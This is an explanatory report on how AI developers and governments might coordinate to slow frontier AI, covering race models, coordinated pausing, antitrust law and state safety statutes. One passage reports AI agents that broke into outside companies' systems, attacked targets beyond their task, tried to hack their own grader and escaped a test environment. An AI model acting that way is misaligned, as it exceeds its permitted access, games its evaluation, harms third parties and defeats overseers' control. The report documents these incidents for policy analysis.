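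Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* illustrates all three with city walls. In the first case, a wall's strength depends on the builders' combined work. If attackers will climb over the lowest section, only the laziest builder's effort counts. If the city has several walls and only the highest matters, only the most energetic builder's effort counts. The economist Scott Barrett gives global examples in Resources' *Why we need to focus on global public goods*. Greenhouse gas emissions add up across countries. Smallpox, whose last case of natural transmission was in Somalia in 1977, would have survived if even one country had failed to stop it. A single country could deflect an asteroid for everyone.

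The incentives differ too. With a weakest-link good, a party that does less than the others lowers the level for itself as well, so it cannot free-ride. Hirshleifer found that groups fall short of the ideal least in this case, more when contributions add up, and most when only the best effort counts, because each member can then hope that somebody else will make it. Barrett is still optimistic about the asteroid because the stakes are so high that one country would gladly pay the full cost.

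Varian shows that for weakest-link goods, the party with the least to gain for its effort determines how reliable the system is for everyone. A larger group is more likely to include a party with little to gain, so reliability falls as the group grows.

Each developer's reports of accidents and near misses add to what everyone can learn, so the value of incident data depends mostly on how much developers report in total. But each developer can read the others' reports while withholding its own. Agreeing on a common format for the reports should be easier than getting companies to file them, because agreeing on a format is a coordination problem in which interests mostly align. *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence* (De Neufville, 2021) distinguishes such problems from competitive ones such as races.

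Evaluation methods are a best-effort good. One excellent test for whether a model is hiding its abilities would serve every developer better than ten poor ones, and a single government or rich company could pay for it. However, Blomquist and colleagues note a tension between sharing safety advances and keeping capabilities with military uses from spreading, which limits publication.

Restraint is closer to a weakest-link good. If four developers hold back models that could help design a pathogen and a fifth lets anyone download one, the first four have achieved little. AI Impacts (2016) lists "mutual restraint" as a separate category, with nuclear non-proliferation as the example, and considers it hard to provide because many countries have strong reasons to want the weapons. Developers know that the least careful among them may determine the overall level of safety. Mengesha cites an Anthropic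 provision that allows the company to lower its required safeguards if another developer passes a danger threshold without them.

Accident risk falls somewhere between a sum and a weakest link. In an invented example, four developers each have a 1% chance of causing a serious accident in a given year, and a fifth has a 20% chance. If the accidents are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − (0.99⁴ × 0.80), or about 23%.

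| Change | Chance of at least one accident in a year |
|---|---|
| No change | 23% |
| The four careful developers halve their risk | 21.6% |
| The four careful developers remove their risk entirely | 20% |
| The careless developer halves its risk | 13.5% |

A modest improvement by the one careless company out of five achieves more than perfect care by the other four. An inspector with time for only one visit should therefore go to the careless company, which may also be the most likely to refuse a voluntary inspection. A careful company can do more good by publishing an inexpensive method that the careless one is willing to adopt than by perfecting its own models.

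### Do customers and courts already reward safety?

Sacks's view that liability and market pressure already discipline developers has support in economics. If companies and customers both know how dangerous products are, a company that sells a risky one loses money and reputation.

Drug companies also profit from being first, yet they do not usually race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think this is most likely because regulation, liability and the market together penalize the companies for their failures. This example supports the case for collective oversight at least as much as it supports the objection, because a drug company cannot sell a new medicine until a regulator approves it.

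The same pressures are weaker for AI. Customers cannot judge the safety of a complex model, and the company that built it may not be able to either. Many victims are not customers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of people whose faces appear in sexual images that somebody else made with AI. Liability is weaker still for harms that nobody can trace or that no company could afford to pay for.

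The objection is still partly right, because all these race models assume that arriving first brings a large reward. Askell and colleagues concede that it may not, since a later entrant can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. In Gan's model, halving how much the reward depends on arriving early lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 49%. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that competition can cause premature releases but can also make firms wait too long, each hoping to learn from its rivals' experiments. If customers can easily switch to a later, safer model, developers have less reason to hurry.

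### The race to the top

Amodei has long argued that a company can use competition to make its rivals safer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls this the "Race to the Top". He means setting an example that market forces push others to follow, rather than building safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI. A company publishes its safety techniques, and others adopt them. Its reputation for responsible practices also helps it recruit. When people join Anthropic because of a particular practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few recruits do this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect.

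The mechanism is plausible, and it suits best-effort goods especially well because one company's published method can help all the others. The evidence is mainly a chief executive's testimony about his own company. The mechanism should also work better for practices that recruits can see and rivals can copy without much sacrifice than for a long delay that loses a company its lead. Even where it works, rivals may respond to the added safety by moving faster. When Gan made safety research more productive in his model, the labs raced faster, which offset between 26% and 34% of the reduction in risk.

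Models differ on whether rivals would slow down if one lab did. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if one firm can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down too. In Gan's model, competitors only partly match the slowdown, and if the prize is small compared with the rest of a lab's value, a little restraint by one lab makes the others speed up.

Amodei also acknowledges that a company has more influence over its rivals when it is ahead, but that staying ahead accelerates the whole field. Although he is the leading advocate of the race to the top, he evidently does not think it is enough. He calls the race to the bottom "very real" and now wants legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators and would limit the speed of development.

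### Whether talk of a race creates one

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that talk of a race is dangerous because people who believe they are in one may cut corners on safety and treat possible partners as enemies. The models used to argue for cooperation could therefore help to undermine it. Askell and colleagues acknowledge a similar risk in their own method, since treating companies as if they cared only about profit can be self-fulfilling.

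This has some support in current politics. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that opponents of AI regulation, including the Trump administration, already cite the danger of losing ground to competitors. It suggests that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if they saw falling behind a rival as unacceptable. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which sets out points of agreement among international researchers, states that framing AI as an adversarial race between great powers is not in the interest of any nation's population.

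In the 2013 model's two-team example, rhetoric that raised enmity from 0.5 to 1 would raise the chance of disaster from zero to 50%, even if the technology stayed the same.

How much the warning weakens the collective case depends on which game the developers are playing. In a prisoner's dilemma, each developer does better by rushing whatever it believes about the others, so keeping quiet about the race would make nobody safer. In a stag hunt, a developer willing to be careful may rush because it has heard that everyone else will. Anyone who describes the race to such developers should be equally ready to publicise evidence that their rivals are holding back.

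## Agreements among AI developers

Frontier developers could agree on common safety rules without waiting for any government. They are few, and some say they would like to. In June 2026 Anthropic's research institute wrote that the company expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers "also did so in a verifiable manner", as Felstead recounts in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026). A developer that thinks this way is in a stag hunt, because it will be careful only if it can trust the others to be careful too.

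Public appeals have not created trust among AI developers. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with catastrophic risks, called on all AI companies to pause their largest training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed the appeal, but no company paused. According to Felstead, this was because none of them could be confident that the others would follow. A workable agreement would have to settle in advance what triggers a pause, who checks that it is happening, and what ends it.

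### Pausing together

Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing* (2023), worked out an agreement of this kind. Their scheme starts from tests for dangerous capabilities, such as finding flaws in software or helping to develop a biological weapon, and has five steps:

1. Developers or outside testers evaluate every frontier model for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it. The developer also stops work on similar models, restricts access to any it has already released, and holds back related research.
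3. Other developers learn of the failure and pause their own work on similar models.
4. The developer isolates the failed model, finds out why it failed, and adds safeguards.
5. Work resumes only when the model meets a safety threshold, which may be stricter than the test it failed.

Under Alaga and Schuett's scheme, a pause begins after every failed test and at no other time, whereas the six-month pause proposed in the 2023 letter would have begun whether or not any model had proved dangerous. Alaga and Schuett left open how bad a result must be to count as a failure, and which models count as "similar" to the one that failed. If "similar" is defined broadly, one company's failed test could halt most of the industry, but if it is defined narrowly, a rival might reach the same dangerous capability a few weeks later.

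The scheme comes in four versions, which differ mainly in who has the power to make a developer stop.

| Version | Who runs the tests | Who tells the other developers | Who enforces the pause | Who decides when work resumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Developers or outside testers | Anyone can read the published results | Nobody, apart from public pressure and whistleblowers | Each developer for itself |
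| Pausing agreement | An outside auditor | The developer whose model failed | The other developers, through penalties in a contract | The developers together |
| Mutual auditor | One auditor that all the developers hire | The auditor | The auditor | The auditor |
| Required pausing | An auditor that the law obliges developers to hire | A regulator | The regulator, with fines | The regulator, on the auditor's advice |

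Alaga and Schuett prefer any of the other versions to voluntary pausing, which they regard as a stopgap. Voluntary pausing needs no contract or new law, but a company can decide that the money or prestige at stake outweighs the public pressure to pause.

A pausing agreement adds a penalty. Courts rarely force a company to keep a contractual promise and usually make it pay for the breach instead, so a developer with a very profitable model could choose to break the agreement and pay the penalty. As with a fine, the penalty must also be larger if the other developers are likely to miss some breaches. Alaga and Schuett suggest tying penalties to revenue to make them large enough.

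They thought the mutual auditor came closest to being both desirable and realistic. One auditor would apply the same tests and thresholds to every developer, would probably be less biased than a company's own staff, and could see inside the models to check that work had stopped. It would also assure each developer that the others were cooperating, which players in a stag hunt can't be sure of. The obstacle is that developers would have to give one organisation the power to cost them billions of dollars on a judgement call. In 2023 only ARC Evals (now called METR) seemed able to do the job.

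In the long run they wanted the law to require pausing, partly because only this version involves a democratically accountable body in the decision. But laws take time, companies may lobby to weaken them, and a regulator may choose not to enforce them.

In a survey that Alaga and Schuett cite, 93% of 51 experts agreed that a developer should pause if it detects sufficiently dangerous capabilities. But the question was about a developer's response to its own model, which is much easier to support than pausing because of another developer's model. Alaga and Schuett also concede that there is no empirical evidence of the scheme's benefits, since nobody has tried it.

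Companies could abuse an agreement to pause development in several ways. A leading developer might trigger a pause dishonestly to hold back its rivals, while a developer that has fallen behind might trigger one to catch up. Companies might train models to pass the tests without making them any safer. They might also keep improving their methods on small models during a pause, then apply all the improvements when it ends, causing a sudden jump in capabilities. The model that an auditor tests may also differ from the one that customers get, as OpenAI's documentation showed was the case for GPT-4.

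They thought a pause was unlikely to let Chinese companies catch up, partly because those companies had less incentive to build frontier language models. That argument is much weaker now that Chinese developers build some of the strongest models that anyone can download. An agreement among American companies alone would leave out serious competitors.

Alaga and Schuett hoped that the new Frontier Model Forum might run a version of the scheme. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI founded this industry body in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The Forum could have required its members to promise to pause, but it has concentrated on sharing knowledge instead. It publishes guidance on testing and risk management and supports safety research, and in March 2025 it announced an agreement under which members tell one another about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities.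 This covers part of the third step, since a member can learn of a danger that another has found, but each member decides for itself how to respond.

### From the July letter to the White House

Support for a coordinated slowdown grew inside frontier AI companies in July 2026. That month, the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) had 1,171 signatures from their employees, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, later rejected a coordinated approach. The letter said that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, which might make capabilities grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them. It said society might therefore need "the option to buy time".

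The letter did not commit any company to anything. The signatories said the means of pacing did not yet exist and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. Fortune (2026) found the wording careful and slightly vague, and suggested the political setting might explain it. The Trump administration had spent two months restricting new models with few published rules. Anthropic had suspended two of its models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and officials had made OpenAI delay the full release of a model.

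Some signatories went further in their personal comments. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted the companies to start designing ways to coordinate voluntarily before the government got involved. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally", so developers had to coordinate to survive.

By the end of July, the kind of incident that worried them had happened at OpenAI. During a cybersecurity test, its AI agents broke into the systems of outside companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. According to Axios, the agents acted on their own and were trying to raise their score. Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced OpenAI to pause its model training.

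*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes the agents as "a fanatically devoted collective". They attacked targets unrelated to their task, which nobody had asked them to attack. Some sacrificed themselves for the group's success, and the group tried to hack the program that was grading it. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was small. Amodei fears that a swarm with the same motives and greater abilities could, within 6 to 12 months, take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. This is the forecast of one well-informed person who also has a policy to recommend. Similar but less severe incidents had happened at companies other than OpenAI, including Amodei's own.

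When OpenAI paused its training, it did roughly what Alaga and Schuett's second step requires. No agreement obliged its rivals to take the third step, in which other developers also pause. Amodei came close to asking for that when he wrote that every frontier company should act as if the incident had happened to them.

In his essay, published on 12 September, he gave two reasons for slowing down: the incident, and the drastically faster progress of AI since about the summer, which he attributed to AI systems helping to build their successors. He had seen little sense in a pause in 2023 because the models of that time could not deceive people or carry out cyberattacks to any significant degree, so researchers would have learned little from the extra time. Today's models do show these problems, and he thinks another year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the danger. He wants outsiders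 to confirm that companies have taken enough time to make their models safe, but he does not want companies to halt training or technical progress.

The plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order. First, each company would admit embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access. Anthropic promised to do this whatever the others did. Next, frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress". Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. The order makes sense for companies that do not trust one another, because the evaluators would let each company check whether the others were keeping to a limit before it had much to lose by keeping to one itself.

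Altman, Musk and Hassabis responded in agreement the same day, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Altman welcomed the idea of consistent federal safety requirements but said OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before starting work. President Trump rejected the calls for regulation and called efforts to limit the technology part of a "conspiracy". Two weeks after the essay, Fortune reported that OpenAI's agents had again escaped a secure test environment and that the company was pausing training for a second time.

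On 29 September the White House and the companies agreed to a much more modest, voluntary Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) counts six companies among the signatories. They included Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. The accord has four layers: safety controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight (Free Press Journal, *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, 2026). It leaves room for later federal legislation, but it creates no legally binding rules, as Kanchwala notes in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (2026).

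All four layers concern a company's internal practices and none limits speed, so a company could satisfy every one and still race. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord is closest to Alaga and Schuett's voluntary version, with a written promise and a presidential ceremony added. Meta, which had stayed out of the call for a coordinated slowdown, did join the accord, but probably only because its terms required so little. The part of Amodei's plan in which companies would limit their pace together had been dropped within 17 days. In November, Amodei published a second essay, which proposes principles for AI legislation and describes voluntary steps Anthropic had taken towards them.

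### What the companies would gain

A joint slowdown could be profitable for the companies that agree to it, whether or not it makes anyone safer. Each frontier developer now spends enormous sums partly because it would lose customers if it fell behind. If they all slow down equally, each can spend less without losing customers to the others. But subscribers wait longer for better models, and smaller competitors may have to follow rules written by the companies they are trying to overtake.

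Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". In a stag hunt, protecting that advantage is the purpose of an agreement, because companies will not take precautions that would ruin them. An antitrust official would be suspicious of the same words, because a cartel also protects its members from competition.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei about much of the problem. He accepts that commercial incentives are driving a race to the bottom and calls the present situation a recipe for the worst possible outcomes, but he objects to who would be in charge. Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it, and it was preparing to go public while telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. Karpf concludes that people should take Amodei's writing just seriously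 enough to stop trusting him with so much power.

Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, are harsher and call the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". But they don't want to forbid safety talks altogether, and they propose a way to structure them until Washington has better leadership.

Officials in the Trump administration used similar language. Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal agencies that enforce antitrust law. He doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for safety regulation and antitrust exemptions at the same time, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the administration later called the request for an exemption "moat-digging", business slang for creating barriers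 to competitors.

The two requests are consistent, though Ferguson's suspicion is understandable. A law that binds every company, or permission to make a deal with rivals, could help a company that wants to slow down but fears its rivals will not. Either could also help a company that wants to shut out competitors. The requests are therefore weak evidence of motive, and the likely effects of a particular agreement are more useful to examine. Embedded evaluators burden only the company that admits them, so Anthropic's promise is hard to explain as an attempt to shut out competitors. A common speed limit is more open to suspicion. If it holds every company to the same rate of improvement, it preserves the lead of whoever is ahead when it starts, which in September 2026 was Anthropic, according to Karpf. A limit that applied only above a certain level of capability would let the others catch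 up, so a leader that accepted it would be giving up an advantage.

The scope of any antitrust exemption also matters, because a cartel would have little use for permission to discuss test results but could benefit greatly if its members were allowed to agree on how fast to release products. Amodei asked for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". According to Law360, the companies later asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption from antitrust liability that would let them pursue a coordinated slowdown.

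### How antitrust law judges a joint slowdown

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Taken literally, this would cover almost any contract, so courts have developed two ways of applying it.

Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the rule of reason, which weighs how much an agreement helps competition against how much it harms it. A few kinds of agreement are illegal *per se*, meaning that courts condemn them without hearing any justification. The standard example is an agreement to fix prices, but agreements to limit output are also included because companies can raise prices by making less. Felstead points out that a coordinated pause resembles an agreement to limit output, since rival companies would promise one another not to build or sell new models. If a judge saw it as an ordinary limit on output,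 the companies would lose without being able to defend it on safety grounds.

Judges do not always apply the strict rule to limits on output. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court applied the rule of reason to a plan that restricted how many college football games could appear on television. It did so because a sports league cannot exist unless the teams agree on some things, but it still struck the plan down. The case would be a weak comparison for AI companies arguing that some cooperation is just as necessary for safe AI, because they all sell models now without any such agreement.

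Even under the rule of reason, safety may not count as a benefit. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to cheaper and worse work, which would endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had already decided that competition was good, and the engineers could not ask a court to make an exception for their industry.

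Felstead sees some room to distinguish AI from the engineers' case. AI's risks are potentially catastrophic and fall largely on people who never bought the product, so a court might be more lenient toward a pause triggered by a failed test and monitored by outsiders. This distinction is weaker than it looks, because a collapsing bridge also kills people who never hired an engineer, and the Court knew that when it ruled. A better argument might be that the engineers permanently banned price competition for all their work, while a pause would be temporary and would let companies keep competing on the models they already sell.

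The legal risk varies among the four versions of coordinated pausing:

- Voluntary pausing raises little concern, because Section 1 applies only to agreements and a company that stops by itself has not agreed to anything.
- A pausing agreement is the most exposed, because competitors promise one another to limit supply.
- A mutual auditor is easier to defend, since each company signs only with the auditor. But one company's failed test still stops another company's product.
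- Required pausing mostly avoids the problem, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring.

Alaga and Schuett, who say they are not antitrust experts, supposed that separate agreements with a third party would be safe under antitrust law. American courts have sometimes found collusion despite such agreements. In 2015 a federal appeals court found that Apple had organised a conspiracy among publishers to raise e-book prices, although each publisher had signed its own contract with Apple. The case shows that separate contracts alone are not a defence, although AI companies would not be using their auditor to raise prices.

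Felstead points out that a private pause works better if the companies commit themselves, notify one another, allow checks and punish anyone who cheats, but that each of these features also helps a plaintiff prove that an agreement exists. The arrangement safest in court is therefore the one Alaga and Schuett thought least likely to work.

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, but it allows exceptions for those that improve products or promote technical progress, provided that consumers get a fair share of the benefit. In 1999 the European Commission let washing-machine manufacturers agree to stop making their least energy-efficient models, partly because this would reduce pollution. The decision is a precedent for competitors jointly withdrawing products for the public's benefit, but officials might not welcome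 an AI slowdown. Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* reports that Europe's antitrust chief has argued that competition among AI companies reduces risk. At about the same time, a senior American official said that enforcers needed to hear more about the proposed collaborations before judging them.

Companies unsure whether a plan would violate antitrust law can describe it to the US Justice Department and request a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge the plan. The FTC issues similar advisory opinions. In 2000, the Justice Department told an electricity research institute that it had no plans to challenge a programme for energy companies to share information about cyber threats. AI companies could probably get such a letter for sharing test methods or reports of dangerous behaviour.

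A Justice Department letter about a joint slowdown would be harder to obtain and would protect the companies less than they might hope. It covers only the conduct that the companies described, and the department may change its position. It also does not bind judges, state attorneys general or private citizens, who can receive three times their losses if they win an antitrust case. As a hypothetical example, if ten million people paid $20 a month for an AI service and a court found that a slowdown made a year's subscription worth 5% less, they would have lost $120 million and the companies would owe them $360 million. Because of this risk, a company's lawyers might advise against an agreement that its chief executive and the Justice Department both support.

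### The subscribers' lawsuit

Four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini filed a case of this kind on 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay. In *Buist v. Anthropic*, they are suing Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the AI business of Musk's company SpaceX, in a federal court in California on behalf of a proposed nationwide class of paying subscribers. They argue that the companies agreed to slow down and that this would make the subscriptions less valuable.

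The plaintiffs complain that the companies took a "shortcut" and tried to "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability", according to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. The plaintiffs do not object if a company slows down by itself, or if the companies ask Congress for regulation or even an antitrust exemption. The plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, said that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between powerful companies control its safety. The lawsuit is close to the position of Sacks and Zuckerberg, who also want each company to answer for its own pace, though Rowley sounds far more alarmed about the technology.

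To win, the plaintiffs must first prove that there was an agreement. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that they built the complaint from the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark that coordination on pace would need a waiver and Altman's that OpenAI would not wait for one. Read together, these sound like a proposal and an acceptance. Altman's full sentence is less damaging, because he wanted to begin the work of giving people confidence in safety, which need not involve slowing down. The complaint also traces the coordination to the July letter, but the letter is weak evidence of a private deal because its signatories were asking the government to act.

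The Supreme Court has made such cases difficult to bring. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), it held that a complaint must contain facts that suggest an actual agreement, and that similar behaviour by competitors is not enough. The plaintiffs will also have to show a loss, which will be hard if the companies kept releasing better models through the autumn. There seems to have been no ruling in the case by early December.

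Even an unsuccessful lawsuit can discourage cooperation. Executives who expect their posts to be quoted in a complaint will say less in public about what they would do if their rivals slowed down. In a stag hunt, such statements help the players trust one another.

### Whether the companies need an exemption

Antitrust specialists disagree about how much new law is needed for AI companies to agree to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities for safety's sake. In November the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, asked several of them how the law should treat such agreements. The Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) describes two positions. One is that no exemption is necessary, because existing principles can recognise cooperation that is genuine and narrowly tailored. The other is that companies need clearer guidance from the enforcement agencies.

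The first position is more convincing for some kinds of cooperation than for others. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, discusses joint safety testing, information sharing and pooled resources. None of these requires keeping a product off the market, so a court would have less reason to object. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that several existing legal routes give companies more room for joint safety work than the debate about a waiver suggests. Altman's reply to Amodei fits this view, at least for work that doesn't limit the speed of development.

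The case for guidance is that uncertainty alone can stop lawful cooperation. A company's lawyers may forbid a meeting about dangerous test results because they don't know whether a court would find it illegal. Anthropic has said that clearer antitrust rules would help determine "whether and how AI labs can collaborate on safety standards", as Lawfare reported in March. The Justice Department and the FTC have since opened a public inquiry into their guidance on collaboration between competitors, and several respondents asked them to protect joint safety work on AI. The agencies could use new guidelines to explain when they would judge a pause under the rule of reason. But the guidelines would not bind a court, so the subscribers could still sue.

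Amodei argues that some of the coordination that would most help pace AI development is "legally challenging" and will need government support. He said that officials would have to permit the companies' discussions but need not take part in them. He is largely right about the law, because a private agreement to limit the speed of development is the kind most likely to be illegal. But the executive branch can't provide all the support he needs. Its officials can promise not to sue, but others could still do so unless Congress changes the Sherman Act.

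Felstead opposes a general antitrust exemption for AI companies and wants a narrow mechanism, with conditions that prevent companies from using it as cover for ordinary collusion. The solution he considers cleanest is a statute requiring frontier developers to stop when a model crosses a specified danger threshold, though in June he thought Congress was unlikely to pass one soon. Such a statute would remove most of the antitrust problem and would also cover companies that refuse to join a voluntary agreement. It would also partly answer Karpf's objection, because legislators would choose the threshold, although the companies would certainly lobby them over where to set it.

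## Binding rules set by governments

The main argument for government rules is that only a law can make every competitor take the same precautions at the same time. Careful developers then stop losing ground to hasty ones, because any developer that skips the precautions faces a penalty.

In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, each developer gained 1 by being hasty, whatever its rival did. Suppose a law imposes an expected penalty of 2 on any hasty release.

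| | B is careful | B is hasty |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 2 |
| **A is hasty** | A gets 2, B gets 0 | A gets −1, B gets −1 |

A now does better by being careful, whether B is careful (3 instead of 2) or hasty (0 instead of −1). Both developers are careful, so each gets 3 instead of the 1 they would have got without the law, and neither pays the penalty.

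If the law instead covers A but not B, A still chooses care, but B faces no penalty, so it chooses haste and gets 4 while A gets 0. A is then worse off than with no law. A developer may therefore be sincere both in supporting a law that binds its main rivals and in opposing one that leaves them out.

### What the existing laws demand

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, was the first American statute aimed specifically at the safety of frontier AI. Governor Gavin Newsom called it a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York followed with the RAISE Act and Illinois with SB 315. The European Union's AI Act had already included duties for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task.

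| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | European Union (models with "systemic risk") |
|---|---|---|---|
| **In force** | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| **Who has the heaviest duties** | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Developers of the most capable models, whatever their revenue |
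| **What they must publish** | A safety framework, and a report with each new model | A safety framework | A summary of the training data; most safety documents go to regulators |
| **Deadline for reporting serious incidents** | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| **Largest fine** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

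SB 53 centres on the safety framework, a document in which a developer explains how it will handle catastrophic risks. According to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill, a large developer must follow its framework as well as publish it. The state's attorney general can sue a company that breaks its framework, which turns a formerly voluntary commitment into a legal duty. But the company writes the framework itself, and can later weaken it if it publishes the change and its reasons.

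*Trust but Verify*, a report by Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) on how to carry out California's SB 53, defends the law's approach as a response to an "evidence dilemma". Lawmakers who act too early may entrench rules that do not work, but waiting leaves the public exposed. SB 53 lets companies design their own precautions, gives officials ways to check the companies' claims, and provides evidence for later laws. Singer and colleagues want California to go further by building its capacity to evaluate models, making sure the government gets enough information about incidents, and preparing for AI that fully automates AI research.

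The New York law was originally stricter. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that the legislature would amend it, because she thought it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports. The amendments replaced a test based on the cost of computing with the revenue threshold and lowered the penalties, according to the National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026). They also created an office inside the state's financial regulator that can write further rules (Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). New York should therefore be able to update its requirements faster than California, whose technology department can only recommend changes to the legislature.

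Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect in January 2027. From 2028, it requires large frontier developers to undergo an annual independent audit. The law firm Morrison Foerster calls this requirement a first for any state in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

The European rules regulate more of what a company does. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a tenth of the computing threshold in SB 53. The developer must test the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply and sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days for reporting incidents, depending on the harm. Most leading American developers signed the code in 2025, but Meta refused. Companies that do not sign must still comply with the Act, though models already on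 the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to do so.

These fines are small compared with the gain from an early release. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in $1 million in about 18 hours, while a month's delay to its main product could cost it more than $40 million. Even the European maximum of 3% is only about 11 days' revenue. This matters less for the state laws, because they mostly punish withholding information, and publishing a document costs much less than delaying a model. A $1 million fine may well persuade a company to file its reports, but it is unlikely to persuade one to hold back a model it badly wants to sell.

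### Disclosure and permission

A disclosure rule requires a company to tell the government or the public what it is doing, while a permission rule requires it to satisfy someone else before it acts. The three state laws are disclosure rules, so a developer could announce that its new model might help people make a biological weapon and still release it, as long as it told the truth and followed its own framework. Medicines are subject to a permission rule, and a drug company that made a similar announcement about one would not be allowed to sell it.

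Europe's law lies between the two. A developer does not need approval before releasing a model, but it must reduce the risks to an acceptable level. The European Commission can order it to restrict, withdraw or recall a released model, which would harm a company with billions in sales far more than the fine.

Disclosure may be enough in a stag hunt, where developers mainly need assurance that the others are being careful too. In a prisoner's dilemma, it helps mainly by informing customers, courts and legislators, who may or may not penalize developers for rushing.

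### Testing modelled on aviation

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei argued in June 2026 that disclosure alone was no longer enough. He wrote that Anthropic had supported transparency laws first because in 2023 and 2024 it expected serious dangers but did not know what form they would take or how to test for them. A stricter law at that point might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real risks. The hacking ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview persuaded him that the dangers had arrived. He argued that frontier models now resembled cars, planes and drugs, which are essential to the economy but can kill many people if their makers are careless. He proposed regulating them on the model of the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies American aircraft, and giving government the power to block or reverse a release.

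Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), published with the essay, works out the details. It would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. They would have to test for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. An independent evaluator would see the models and the company's unredacted risk report, and would publish its own view. A government agency could then act if it found one of four faults:

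- the company had not completed or published the required reports and evaluations
- the evaluator was not independent or qualified
- the evaluator had too little time or access
- the company's assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards.

The agency could seek fines, bar the company from releasing more models until it fixed the problems, or in extreme cases restrict models already in use. Penalties for skipping evaluations or failing to report incidents would grow with repeated violations and the company's worldwide revenue, which would address the weakness of a flat $1 million fine.

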